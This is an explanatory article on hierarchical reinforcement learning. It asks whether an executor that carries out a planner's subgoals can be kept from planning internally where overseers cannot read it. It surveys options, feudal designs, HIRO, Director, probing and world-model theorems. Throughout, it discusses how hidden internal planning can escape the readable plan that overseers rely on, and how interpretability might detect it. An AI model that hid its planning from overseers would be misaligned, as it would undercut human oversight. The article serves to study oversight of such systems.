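# Can an AI be limited to carrying out subgoals without learning to plan internally?

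## What does it mean to carry out a subgoal without planning?

Some AI systems divide a task between a planner, which chooses intermediate goals, and an executor, which chooses the actions to achieve each one. In a delivery robot, the planner might choose "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor", and the executor would turn each goal into movements of the wheels or legs. Engineers use this division in robots, game-playing programs and software agents that run on language models. The executor may simply react to its current input, or it may form its own plan inside its network, where nobody reads it. The terms for distinguishing these cases come mostly from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

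### Agents, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of every object in a room. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that the agent collects more reward over time.

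"Over time" needs a definition, because a reward now and a reward in a hundred steps may not count alike. The usual measure is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99. An agent that reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps gets a discounted reward of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps gets 0.84, so the agent has a slight incentive to be quick. The discount factor also roughly determines the horizon, which is how many steps ahead rewards still matter. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a factor of 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call such an agent myopic.

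A value function gives the return that an agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. Agents can learn it from experience with a simple update:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

In this formula, s′ is the state that followed s, r is the reward on the way, and η is a small step size. Each visit moves the estimate for a state towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. A reward at the end of a corridor first raises the estimate for the last square, then for the square before it, and eventually for the entrance. The Q function similarly gives the expected return for each action in each state. With an accurate Q function for the best policy, an agent can act well over a long horizon by taking the action with the largest value in each state. It doesn't predict what will happen when it chooses, because the values learned in training already include expected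 future rewards.

Model-free training works without an explicit model for predicting the environment. In model-based training, the agent learns or receives such a model, and Murphy distinguishes two uses for it. In decision-time planning, the agent searches over possible futures from its current state, scores them, takes the first action of the best one, and repeats. The time needed for an exhaustive search grows exponentially with its depth, so practical programs search selectively. In background planning, the model generates simulated experience during training to improve the policy, which can then choose actions immediately.

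The label "model-free" describes how an agent is trained, and the trained network may still plan internally. Bush, Chung and colleagues found internal planning in a model-free agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

### Why divide the work?

A subgoal is an intermediate state or result that the planner sets for the executor to achieve. The executor's policy takes the state and the subgoal as inputs. Researchers write it as π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s given goal g. In the simplest training scheme, the executor receives a reward of 1 when the state matches the goal and 0 otherwise. The same goal-conditioned policy can be used for many goals.

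Subgoals are appealing partly because they are efficient, since a few choices among them can replace hundreds of choices among single actions. They also help with oversight. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, points out that the forces at a robot's joints are very hard to interpret, while people can follow a sequence of named skills and correct it. Dividing behaviour into segments also makes low-level mistakes easier to locate, because an observer can check whether each segment reached its end. The survey also notes that not every hierarchical method produces behaviour people can interpret.

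An executor that only has to reach the next subgoal seems easier to predict than one that pursues a distant aim, and it seems to have less need to model the distant future. But if it plans internally, the readable plan no longer covers all the planning in the system. There is also a practical reason to make executors more capable. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door needing an unusual push and jiggle, which a more flexible low-level policy could have opened.

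### The robot and the crate

A warehouse robot might receive its subgoals from a planner. If the subgoal is "go to the doorway" and the floor is open, the robot can keep moving in whichever direction brings it closer. A shelf may block its way, but the robot can back off, follow the shelf to its end and continue.

Now the planner sends "push the crate to the doorway". The robot has no gripper, so it can push the crate but not pull it. The doorway is in the east wall. A shelf runs out from the same wall just south of the doorway, and the crate stands on the south side of the shelf. If the robot only makes pushes that bring the crate closer to the doorway, it may push north until the crate meets the shelf and then east until it meets the wall. The crate is then permanently stuck in the corner, because the robot would have to stand inside the shelf or the wall to push it out. To get the crate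 to the doorway, the robot must first push it west past the end of the shelf, then north, and then back east.

So the robot must either look ahead or have learned the answer beforehand. The same problem arises in Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, and one careless move can make a puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the obvious first push, onto the nearest target, blocks a corridor the agent still needs.

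*When to Plan* (2026) provides some experimental support. Its agent learned to switch between a fast reactive policy and explicit plans of different lengths. Of the five tasks, only Box Push had mistakes that the agent could not undo. The results suggest that it learned to avoid reactive control and short plans there in states where an error would mean failure. In a robot-arm task called Fetch, it used reactive control more than 75% of the time. Because this agent had a separate planning routine, the experiment is evidence about when looking ahead helps, but it doesn't show how an executor without such a routine would manage. Still, it fits the crate example, in which the planning needed depends on the subgoal and its surroundings, and calling a component an executor does not reduce it. Even a nearby goal may require looking far ahead.

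### Four things that look alike from outside

Suppose the robot correctly pushes the crate west. The push alone does not show how the robot chose it. Sion (2026) makes the same point in *Before the Choice* about an agent that turns left at a junction. The agent may have deliberated over two paths, used a cached response to a familiar scene or followed a local decision rule.

The simplest possibility is that the robot reacts to the present state using a rule that ignores later consequences. Examples are "push the crate closer" and "push crates away from shelves", the second of which might happen to give the right answer here.

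Stored planning also involves no search at the moment of acting, but its choices are far-sighted because training has stored good long-range choices in the weights. A robot that has pushed crates around thousands of simulated shelves may have a network that maps this kind of layout straight to "west". In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) started from a chess network that the open-source project Leela Chess Zero had trained to imitate the results of a tree search. The network picks its move in a single pass, with no search program running, and it solved 93.9% of 100,000 puzzles. Its accuracy was 77% on positions with a forced checkmate in four moves.

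Having a world model is different from planning. In reinforcement learning, a world model usually means information that predicts which state follows from a given state and action. The robot's network might contain the information that another push east will leave the crate against the wall, yet the robot might still choose its pushes by habit. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use the term more loosely in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They require only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, as a robot vacuum cleaner might represent its place on a floor plan. The network doesn't have to be able to simulate the results of actions. They also argue that perfect performance doesn't prove a network has a world model, since a lookup table could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe.

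A network plans internally when it represents possible future actions, uses such predictions to evaluate them by their consequences, and acts on the result. In the warehouse, it would represent "north, then east", predict that the crate would jam, switch to the route around the shelf and push west.

These categories can overlap in one network. Miłosz and colleagues note evidence that Leela's networks have learned some look-ahead, so a system trained to store the results of search may also search a little internally. Sion describes an intermediate case, the successor representation, which stores predictions of the states an agent will visit later. It can support flexible choices without the agent having to simulate every path when it decides.

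Whether an executor recalls a stored answer or searches for one matters most when circumstances change. A stored answer depends on how well training carries over to the new situation, whereas searching at decision time can fit the answer to that situation. An executor that plans internally may therefore cope with a warehouse it has never seen, but its methods there will be harder to predict from its record in a familiar one.

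### A test for internal planning

Older definitions of decision-time planning assume that the agent consults an explicit world model, so they are hard to apply to a network without one. Bush and colleagues drop that assumption. They treat a plan as a sequence of potential future actions, and they require the agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. The agent can make those predictions in any way. They deliberately exclude background planning, so a robot that only recalls "west" from training does not count as planning, even if its training involved a lot of planning.

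The second condition is the hardest to check. A network may represent a sequence of future actions because training has made it familiar, without evaluating the outcomes. One sign of evaluation would be a network that first represents the route into the corner, then drops it for the longer one before the robot has moved. Bush and colleagues' evidence on this point consists largely of such examples.

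The test was designed for an agent that pursues a whole task alone, but it also applies to an executor if the subgoal is included among the inputs. A plan that ends at the subgoal, such as reaching a doorway, can still pass, so the test determines whether an executor plans but not how far beyond its subgoal it looks.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers often start looking for plans inside a network by training a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. A linear probe multiplies the activations by learned weights to produce a score for each possible answer. For the warehouse robot, the probe might predict the direction in which the crate will next leave a given square of the floor. Researchers record the activations and what the robot does next, then train the probe to predict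 the robot's behavior from the activations. They also train a second probe on the raw input alone. If the second probe does as well, the network may have added nothing, and the first probe may be working out the answer itself.

Even if a probe reads a value from a network perfectly, the network may not use that value. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) includes an example of a tiny network that takes three numbers and has three internal units. The first unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the last number. The output is just the value of the second unit. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers from the first unit without error, but changing that unit from 5 to 50 leaves the output at 9.

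Changing the unit and watching the output is a causal intervention. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then confirming them with interventions or other methods. Bush and colleagues took the direction in activation space that their probe had learned for a concept, such as "a box will leave this square to the right", and added it to the agent's activations at that square. If the agent uses the concept to plan, its later behaviour should change to match. They also added random directions as a control, because any large enough disturbance can change a network's behaviour.

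In the warehouse, the equivalent would be to write "the crate goes east" into the robot's network and see whether the robot then pushes the crate into the corner. The final action needs a separate check. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero on puzzles that it gets wrong. Probes could decode the correct continuation from the network, and interventions showed that it was causally important, but later layers overrode it in favour of safer play.

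A failure to find a plan is also hard to interpret. Sion tested whether a probe could read from a language model's activations how a path the model had not chosen would continue. In a version that blocked several shortcuts, accuracy was 52.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance. Sion does not conclude that the model lacked this representation, because a negative result applies only to the probe used and the cases it covered. Similarly, if engineers probe an executor and find no plan, how strong that evidence is depends on whether their method can find plans in a network known to make them.

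## How do hierarchical systems divide planning from execution?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning offers several ways to split an agent into a planner and an executor. Researchers developed most of them to speed up learning on long tasks. Each design specifies what information the executor receives, what it is rewarded for, and when the planner takes over again. Those choices affect how far ahead the executor benefits from looking, though the designers were not trying to control its internal planning.

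### Options

An option is a course of action that can last many steps, such as opening a door or crossing a room. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define it by three parts:

- The initiation set contains the states in which the option may start.
- The internal policy π gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs.
- The termination function β gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there.

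An option for opening doors might start only where there is a door. Its policy would direct the agent to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and its termination function would end the option once the door was open.

The planner in this design is a policy that chooses among options. It picks one that can start in the current state, and the option's internal policy then chooses every action until the option ends. After each step, the option ends with the probability that β gives for the new state. When it ends, the planner chooses again. This scheme is known as call-and-return because it resembles a program that calls a subroutine and waits for it to finish. An option can also time out after a set number of steps if its termination function depends on what has happened since it started.

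The executor sees the current state and sometimes the history since the option began. The definition of an option does not include a reward for the executor. An engineer can write the option's internal policy by hand or train it with a separate reward for reaching a subgoal.

To choose between options, the planner needs to know where each one leads and how long it takes. Sutton and colleagues give it a model with two parts. The first is the discounted reward collected while the option runs, where k is the number of steps it happens to take:

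r(s, o) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁]

The second combines the chance of ending in a state s′ with a penalty for delay:

p(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ × P(o ends in s′ after k steps)

The value of starting option o in state s is r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o)V(s′), where the sum runs over all states s′ in which the option might end.

Their test environment, a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, shows how this works. The discount factor is 0.9. A move succeeds with probability 2/3; otherwise the agent goes in one of the other directions. Each room has two options, one for each exit. To simplify the arithmetic, this example assumes instead that a failed move leaves the agent in place, and that there are no rewards inside the room.

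The agent stands three squares from the east exit. It crosses one square at the first attempt with probability 2/3, which contributes 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6 to the model. It needs exactly two attempts with probability 2/9, which contributes 2/9 × 0.81 = 0.18. Each further attempt contributes 0.3 times as much as the last, so the total for one square is 0.6 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.857. For three squares, the total is 0.857³, or about 0.63.

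If the east exit has a value of 0.9, the option of going there is worth 0.63 × 0.9 = 0.57. If the west exit is only one square away but has a value of 0.6, that option is worth 0.857 × 0.6 = 0.51. The planner chooses east by comparing these two numbers, without simulating any movement inside the room.

Planning with these options is much faster than planning with single moves. When the goal was in a hallway, two rounds of calculation with the options gave accurate values for every square in the four rooms. After two rounds with single moves, accurate values had spread only two squares from the goal.

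The option's policy contains all the foresight needed inside a room. It follows a shortest path to one exit while minimising the risk of entering the other by accident. Sutton and colleagues supplied these policies ready-made, so their executor is a clear case of stored planning. But a policy that searched through possible futures before every move, or one that chose among smaller options, would also fit the definition of an option. If it ended in the same states after the same number of steps and collected the same rewards, the planner's model of it would be identical to its model of the ready-made policy.

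Waiting for an option to finish can waste steps. In a navigation task with seven landmarks, the best route that visited each chosen landmark took 600 steps. Sutton and colleagues then had the agent compare, at every step, the value of continuing its current option with the value of choosing again, and switch whenever choosing again was worth more. The agent could now turn toward the next landmark before reaching the current one, and it arrived in 474 steps. The best possible route took 425. They also proved that interrupting options this way never lowers the expected return. Interruption lets the planner choose more often but doesn't change the option's internal policy.

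### Feudal reinforcement learning

The options framework does not specify what the executor should be rewarded for. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) had already proposed a strict rule, modelled on a feudal hierarchy, under which each manager sets tasks for the level below and rewards it for completing them.

"Feudal Reinforcement Learning" (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) uses the example of a maze divided into quarters, with each quarter divided into quarters again, and so on down to single squares. Each region has a manager, which can order the level below to move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region, or to search for the goal within the present one. Only the lowest level moves the agent.

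Reward hiding is one of two principles that govern what passes between levels. A manager rewards the level below for reaching its assigned subgoal, even if the subgoal was a bad choice. If the lower level misses the subgoal, it gets no reward, even if its actions happened to achieve the manager's own goal. The lower levels can therefore learn to carry out subgoals before the system has ever reached its overall goal.

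Information hiding works in both directions. A lower level has no access to the task its manager received from above. The manager observes the maze only at the level of detail at which it gives orders, and a higher manager has no access to the choices the manager below it made to satisfy a command.

Each level learns Q values based on the agent's location and the current order. In the maze, these values reflect the length of the path to the region specified in the order. Control returns to a manager only when the agent enters a different region at that manager's level, however many moves that takes. So a lower level has to find a route of many steps without learning anything about the final destination.

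A manager in the middle of this hierarchy executes orders from the level above and plans for the level below. It carries out the order "go south" by choosing a series of smaller regions. A rule that executors must never choose subgoals would therefore eliminate the middle levels.

Dayan and Hinton compared their feudal system with ordinary Q-learning in a 32-by-32 maze. The feudal system was slower to reach the goal at first, then became much quicker, and the pattern was similar after they moved the goal. They had made little effort to tune either system, so the size of the difference means little. The feudal system did not learn an explicit model of how actions change the state.

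The hiding principles were meant to make learning more efficient, since a level that receives less information has fewer situations to learn about. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that a lower level that knew the larger task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. Hiding that task removes one reason for the lower level to pursue the final goal, but it doesn't restrict how that level works out its route.

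### FeUdal Networks

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to deep neural networks, calling the planner the manager and the executor the worker. Both receive the same processed version of the screen, and both have memory. The planner outputs a direction in a learned internal state space, and the executor combines the directions from recent steps with its own processing of the screen to choose an action.

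The executor's subgoal reward measures whether the state has moved in the requested directions:

rᴵₜ = (1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), for i from 1 to c

Here gₜ₋ᵢ is the direction that the planner gave i steps ago, and sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ is how the state has changed since then. The cosine is 1 if the change is in the requested direction, 0 if it is at right angles to it, and −1 if it is opposite. The distance travelled doesn't affect the cosine. For example, if the state has moved three units in the requested direction and four units sideways, the cosine is 0.6. Vezhnevets and colleagues set c to 10, so each direction affects the executor's reward for ten steps.

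The executor also receives the environment's reward. Its objective is R + αRᴵ, where R is the return from the task, Rᴵ is the return from following directions, and α is the weight on Rᴵ. Vezhnevets and colleagues call this a softer approach than complete reward hiding. The executor can therefore gain from looking ahead to anything that affects the task's score, including events unrelated to its current direction. It may even gain by ignoring a direction if another action brings enough reward from the task.

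They also trained a version in which the executor learned from the direction reward alone. This version did better than the other simplified versions they tried but worse than the full design, so reward hiding reduced performance in their games.

The executor's discount factor extends its horizon beyond the ten steps over which a direction counts. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many traps and few rewards, Vezhnevets and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for the executor and 0.999 for the planner. The horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the executor's was about 100 steps and the planner's about 1,000. In most of their other Atari games, the executor's factor was 0.95, which gives a horizon of about 20 steps.

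The division produced recognisable subgoals. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, two of them corresponded roughly to the ladder and the key. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the researchers held one direction constant at a time, and with one of these the submarine surfaced for air. The directions were meaningful partly because the researchers trained the planner separately. If training signals had passed back from the executor's actions into the planner, the directions could have become internal codes with no meaning of their own.

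### HIRO: rewards for distance

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, a method that returns to a stricter separation between planner and executor. Only the planner receives the environment's reward. Every c steps, it gives the executor a subgoal, which is a desired change in what the agent observes, such as the position of its body and limbs. The executor receives as input the current state and the change that remains.

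Between the planner's choices, a fixed formula updates the subgoal so that the target stays in the same place:

gₜ₊₁ = sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁

The reward is the negative distance to that target after each action:

rₜ = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

For example, a robot at position 2 might receive the subgoal "+5", which means position 7. If it moves to position 3, its reward is −4 and its new subgoal is "+4". If it then moves to position 5, the reward is −2 and the subgoal becomes "+2".

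Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO with a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. One task, Ant Push, closely resembles the warehouse crate problem. If the robot heads straight for its target, it pushes a block into its own path. To reach the target, it must first go left around the block, then push the block to the right. HIRO succeeded in 92% of trials on average, while a single policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress on this and the other ant tasks.

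A planner can make Ant Push easy for the executor by setting subgoals that move it left first and right later. Each subgoal then needs only a short movement, and the foresight is in the choice of subgoals. However, HIRO's planner is itself a network trained with a model-free method, and it runs no search program. It is called a planner because of its job in the system, and one cannot tell from the success rate whether either network looks ahead internally.

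Training both networks together causes another problem. Suppose that early in training the planner set the subgoal "+5" but the executor achieved only "+2". Once the executor improves, the planner's stored record pairs "+5" with a result the executor would no longer produce. HIRO replaces the old subgoal with the one that would make the current executor most likely to repeat the recorded actions. It chooses from ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. Here the new subgoal might be "+2".

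Nachum and colleagues also tried to avoid the problem by training the executor on random subgoals for two million steps and then freezing it. A frozen executor would be easier to oversee, because engineers could examine it once and know that its weights would not change. This approach helped in a simple task in which the ant gathered apples. In the harder navigation tasks, the frozen executor did worse than one that kept learning, because different stages of those tasks needed different kinds of movement.

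### Learning to reach any goal

An executor that serves a planner must handle many subgoals, including some it has never received. An ordinary value function V(s) covers only one. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, added the goal as an input, giving V(s, g). In their simplest version, the agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal state, which ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9 and reliable movements, a goal one step away has a value of 1, a goal three steps away 0.81, and a goal ten steps away about 0.39. The values therefore reflect how long it takes to get from one state to another.

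One way to train the function was to arrange known values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal. The next step was to find a short list of numbers for each row and each column, so that combining a row's list with a column's list approximately reproduced the value in the cell where they met. Neural networks then learned to produce these lists from descriptions of states and goals, so they could estimate values for combinations missing from the table. In a maze of four rooms, a function trained on goals in only three of them could also guide an agent to goals in the fourth.

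The same extension works for action values, giving Q(s, a, g), so an executor can follow stored values towards whichever goal it receives.

Goals are hard to learn if the agent rarely reaches them. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent gets −1 per step until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that acts at random will almost never succeed, and its failed attempts all get the same low score.

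They replay a failed attempt as if its final state had been the goal. In the warehouse, a robot that tried to push a crate to the doorway but jammed it in a corner would store the attempt twice, once as a failure under the original goal and once as a success under the goal "put the crate in that corner". This is legitimate because the goal influences the robot's choices but not how the crate moves. It requires a learning method that can use experience gathered while the agent was pursuing a different goal. A standard learning algorithm solved the bit problem for up to 13 bits without this technique and up to 50 with it.

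Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm on tasks that included sliding a puck to a target beyond its reach. The arm had to hit the puck with the right force because it could not correct the puck's path afterwards. Even a single, clearly specified subgoal can therefore require an action that produces the right outcome many steps later. The policy might have learned a relation between target distance and force, or it might predict where each hit would send the puck.

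Hindsight relabelling gives the executor new examples of how to reach goals, while HIRO's relabelling corrects the planner's records. Nachum and colleagues also tried adding randomly chosen goals to the executor's training. Learning sped up at first but soon levelled off. They suggest this was because the executor had to learn to reach almost any conceivable goal, when the planner would have set only some of them.

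### Director: practice inside a world model

Most of the designs since feudal learning don't use an explicit model of the environment. Director, introduced in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022), instead trains both its planner and its executor inside a learned world model. The model first learns to turn camera images into compact internal states and to predict how those states change after each action. The planner and executor then improve by practising on sequences the model generates, while the model continues to learn from real experience.

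The planner chooses a new goal every eight steps. The executor receives the model's current state and the goal, both of which are lists of 1,024 numbers, and its reward depends on their similarity:

r = (g/m) · (s/m), where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖s‖

This reward depends on size as well as direction, unlike the direction reward in FeUdal Networks. The executor gets the full reward of 1 only if the state matches the goal in both. If the state points in the same direction as the goal but is only half as large, the reward is 0.5.

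The executor gets no reward from the task itself. Hafner (2022), in a blog post also titled *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, says that it therefore "has no knowledge of the task". Its reward contains no information about the task, but the executor still sees a detailed state from a model that has learned to predict the environment. When Hafner and colleagues also gave the executor the task reward, performance improved, as it had in FeUdal Networks. A developer who cared only about the score would therefore have a reason to give the executor the task reward in both designs.

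Director solved all four mazes in which a four-legged robot had only a first-person camera and received a reward only at the goal. Dreamer, an agent that uses a similar world model but no hierarchy, solved only the smallest. Director's world model can also turn the planner's goals into pictures. In one maze, the pictures showed a coloured wall, then the target object, then the wall behind it. An overseer can see from these pictures where the executor is supposed to go, but not how it will choose its movements.

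Training in a world model is background planning, but when Director acts, its executor chooses each movement from the current state and the goal, without a separate search through the model. Any look-ahead at that point would have to happen inside the executor's own network.

### How far ahead does the executor benefit from looking?

A simple version of these designs would give the executor a subgoal g for c steps and count only the rewards in that period. Its objective would be:

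J = E[r(s₁, g) + γr(s₂, g) + … + γᶜ⁻¹r(s_c, g)]

The first action affects s₁ directly and can affect every later state. If c is 1, the executor only needs to choose the action with the best immediate result. If c is larger, the best first action may temporarily make things worse.

Suppose the warehouse robot stands against a thin partition, and its subgoal is the square directly on the other side. The way round takes five moves: two along the partition, one past its end and two back. Counting distance in squares, the robot will be 2, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0 squares from its subgoal. If it stays where it is, the distance remains 1. Using a distance reward like HIRO's, without discounting, the totals are:

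| Steps that count | Stay at the partition | Go round |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 5 | −5 | −8 |
| 8 | −8 | −8 |
| 10 | −10 | −8 |

Over five steps the robot gets more reward by staying where it is, but over ten it gets more by going round, even though its first two moves take it further from the subgoal. The number of steps needed to make the detour worthwhile depends on the reward. If the robot received 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, five steps would be enough.

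An executor rewarded over c steps therefore has an incentive to take account of consequences up to c steps ahead. This doesn't show that the executor plans, because stored values can produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward.

Actual designs usually give the executor reason to look further ahead than this simple version does. In HIRO, the executor learns its Q function from the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, with no cut-off after c steps. The discount factor is 0.99, so rewards a hundred steps ahead still carry considerable weight. Director divides its practice sequences into pieces of eight steps, but a value function estimates what the executor would earn afterwards if it kept the same goal. Hafner and colleagues included this so that the executor could learn to reach distant goals, and they found that the planner often chose the most distant goals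 the executor could achieve. The interval between the planner's decisions is therefore a poor measure of how far ahead the executor needs to look.

Choosing a smaller c would reduce the executor's incentive to plan if its rewards stopped after c steps. It would also shift work to the planner, which would have to specify the detour in smaller pieces. When Vezhnevets and colleagues reduced the planner's horizon from ten steps to one, performance fell, though by less than in most of their other simplified versions. Their executor still received the game's reward, so the experiment didn't test an executor trained only for the next step.

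These designs divide goals, information and rewards between a planner and an executor, but none of them prevents the executor from planning internally. Any limits on that come from the particular networks used. HIRO's executor has two hidden layers of 300 units and no memory from one step to the next, which leaves little room for a long search. The executor in FeUdal Networks has a memory of 256 units that it can update at every step. An engineer could give either design a much larger executor without changing its subgoals, its rewards or how often the planner intervenes.

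## Does reaching subgoals require a model of the world, and does a model bring planning?

A large executor network has the capacity to plan internally, but training may not teach it to. One argument for expecting planning is that an agent needs a world model to reach many different goals, and that a network with a world model will use it to plan. The first claim has now been proved, but under conditions that don't fit a typical executor. The second rests on informal arguments about what training favours.

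### Goals, depth and failure rate

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that does well enough on a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain an accurate world model. They define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, that is, how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state.

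The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and probabilities that stay the same over time. It also assumes that the agent observes the whole state and always takes the same action given the same history and goal. The environment must also be "communicating", meaning that some sequence of actions can take the agent from any state to any other. This rules out environments with traps, such as a warehouse where a crate can jam permanently in a corner.

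The simplest goals consist of a set of states or actions and a time, which can be now, the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues build longer goals by putting simple ones in order, and the depth n is the number of simple goals in the sequence. "Go to the shelf, then to the ramp, then to the charger" has a depth of 3. A goal can also include alternatives, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot can repair a machine itself or find an engineer and report the fault. Its best choice depends on how likely each option is to succeed.

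The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent. If that agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it with probability at least 0.6. The theorem requires this for every goal up to depth n.

### Reading probabilities from choices

Suppose an observer wants to learn how often a warehouse robot gets up a slippery ramp when it tries. The observer cannot look inside the robot, but can give it goals and watch what it does.

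The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. Both involve ten attempts at the ramp, and the robot returns to the foot of the ramp after each one. If the robot starts by turning left, it succeeds if at most k attempts work; if it starts by turning right, it succeeds if more than k work. Its first turn therefore shows which outcome it has bet on.

If the true probability of getting up the ramp is 0.7, the chances of winning are:

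| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first turn |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

As the observer raises k, a perfect robot switches from right to left at k = 7. The observer subtracts a half from the switching point and divides by the number of attempts to get an estimate of 0.65. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. A robot with δ = 0.5 is allowed to take a bet only half as likely to succeed as the better one. It might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anything from 0.55 to 0.75. The observer can reconstruct the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

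The main result, Theorem 1, limits the error of the estimate P̂:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the limit on the error is about 0.71 at depth 2 and 0.10 at depth 51. If δ is 0.5, the limit at depth 51 rises only to 0.14. An agent that succeeds half as often as a perfect agent can therefore still contain a fairly accurate model, provided that it does so on long goals. The limit is uninformative at depth 2, because an estimate can't be wrong by more than 0.5 when the true value is 0.5. It first drops below 0.5 at depth 4.

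The limit on error is larger relative to the probability when an event is rare. If P is 0.01, the limit for a perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability. So an agent can satisfy the theorem's conditions and still have a poor estimate of how often an unlikely accident happens.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each length, and queried them with goals of increasing depth. For agents with 500 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600. For agents with 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 to 0.031. Agents at every level of training failed completely on some goals, so Theorem 1's guarantee didn't apply to them, but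 the procedure still worked well on average.

Each of these model-based agents had built an explicit model from its experience and used it to choose actions, but the procedure had access only to the choices. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an observer can recover an agent's model from its choices when it has one. It doesn't test whether model-free training produces a model.

### Models in pieces

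Requiring an agent to do well on every goal up to some depth is very demanding. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that if a deterministic agent is imperfect and acts only on its current state and goal, then for any failure rate below 1, the agent will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal.

Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. They build goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition, and check whether the agent does well on them. If it does, its behaviour gives an accurate estimate of that transition's probability, even if its model is wrong elsewhere. In their example at depth 100, the new limit on the error is 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier theorem. The check requires measuring the true probability independently, which an engineer might do with a simulator.

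They also tried this in a maze with 625 squares, using an agent that planned routes on an incomplete model. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the agent often got stuck in loops.

This suggests that an executor's model of the world would be uneven. For example, a robot that reliably gets crates up ramps may contain accurate information about ramps but very little about the rest of the building.

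### Goals due at the next step

At depth 1, Theorem 1 gives no limit, because n − 1 is zero. To find out whether this was a weakness of their proof or a fact about short-sighted agents, Richens and colleagues studied goals that the agent must achieve at the next step. Theorem 2 shows that one can infer nothing about the size of any transition probability from the choices of an agent that is optimal for all such goals.

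For a next-step goal, the agent only has to pick the action most likely to reach the goal set. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect, so every choice is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. An observer who sees only the choices can't rule out such an environment, so any transition probability could lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

Rewarding only the next step, as some training methods do, doesn't guarantee an executor with no world model. Theorem 2 is about actions, and a network can contain more information than its actions reveal. If the goal is to be at the top of the ramp after the next move, the Q value of driving forward is the probability of getting up, 0.7. A network that computes accurate Q values for enough next-step goals therefore contains the transition probabilities.

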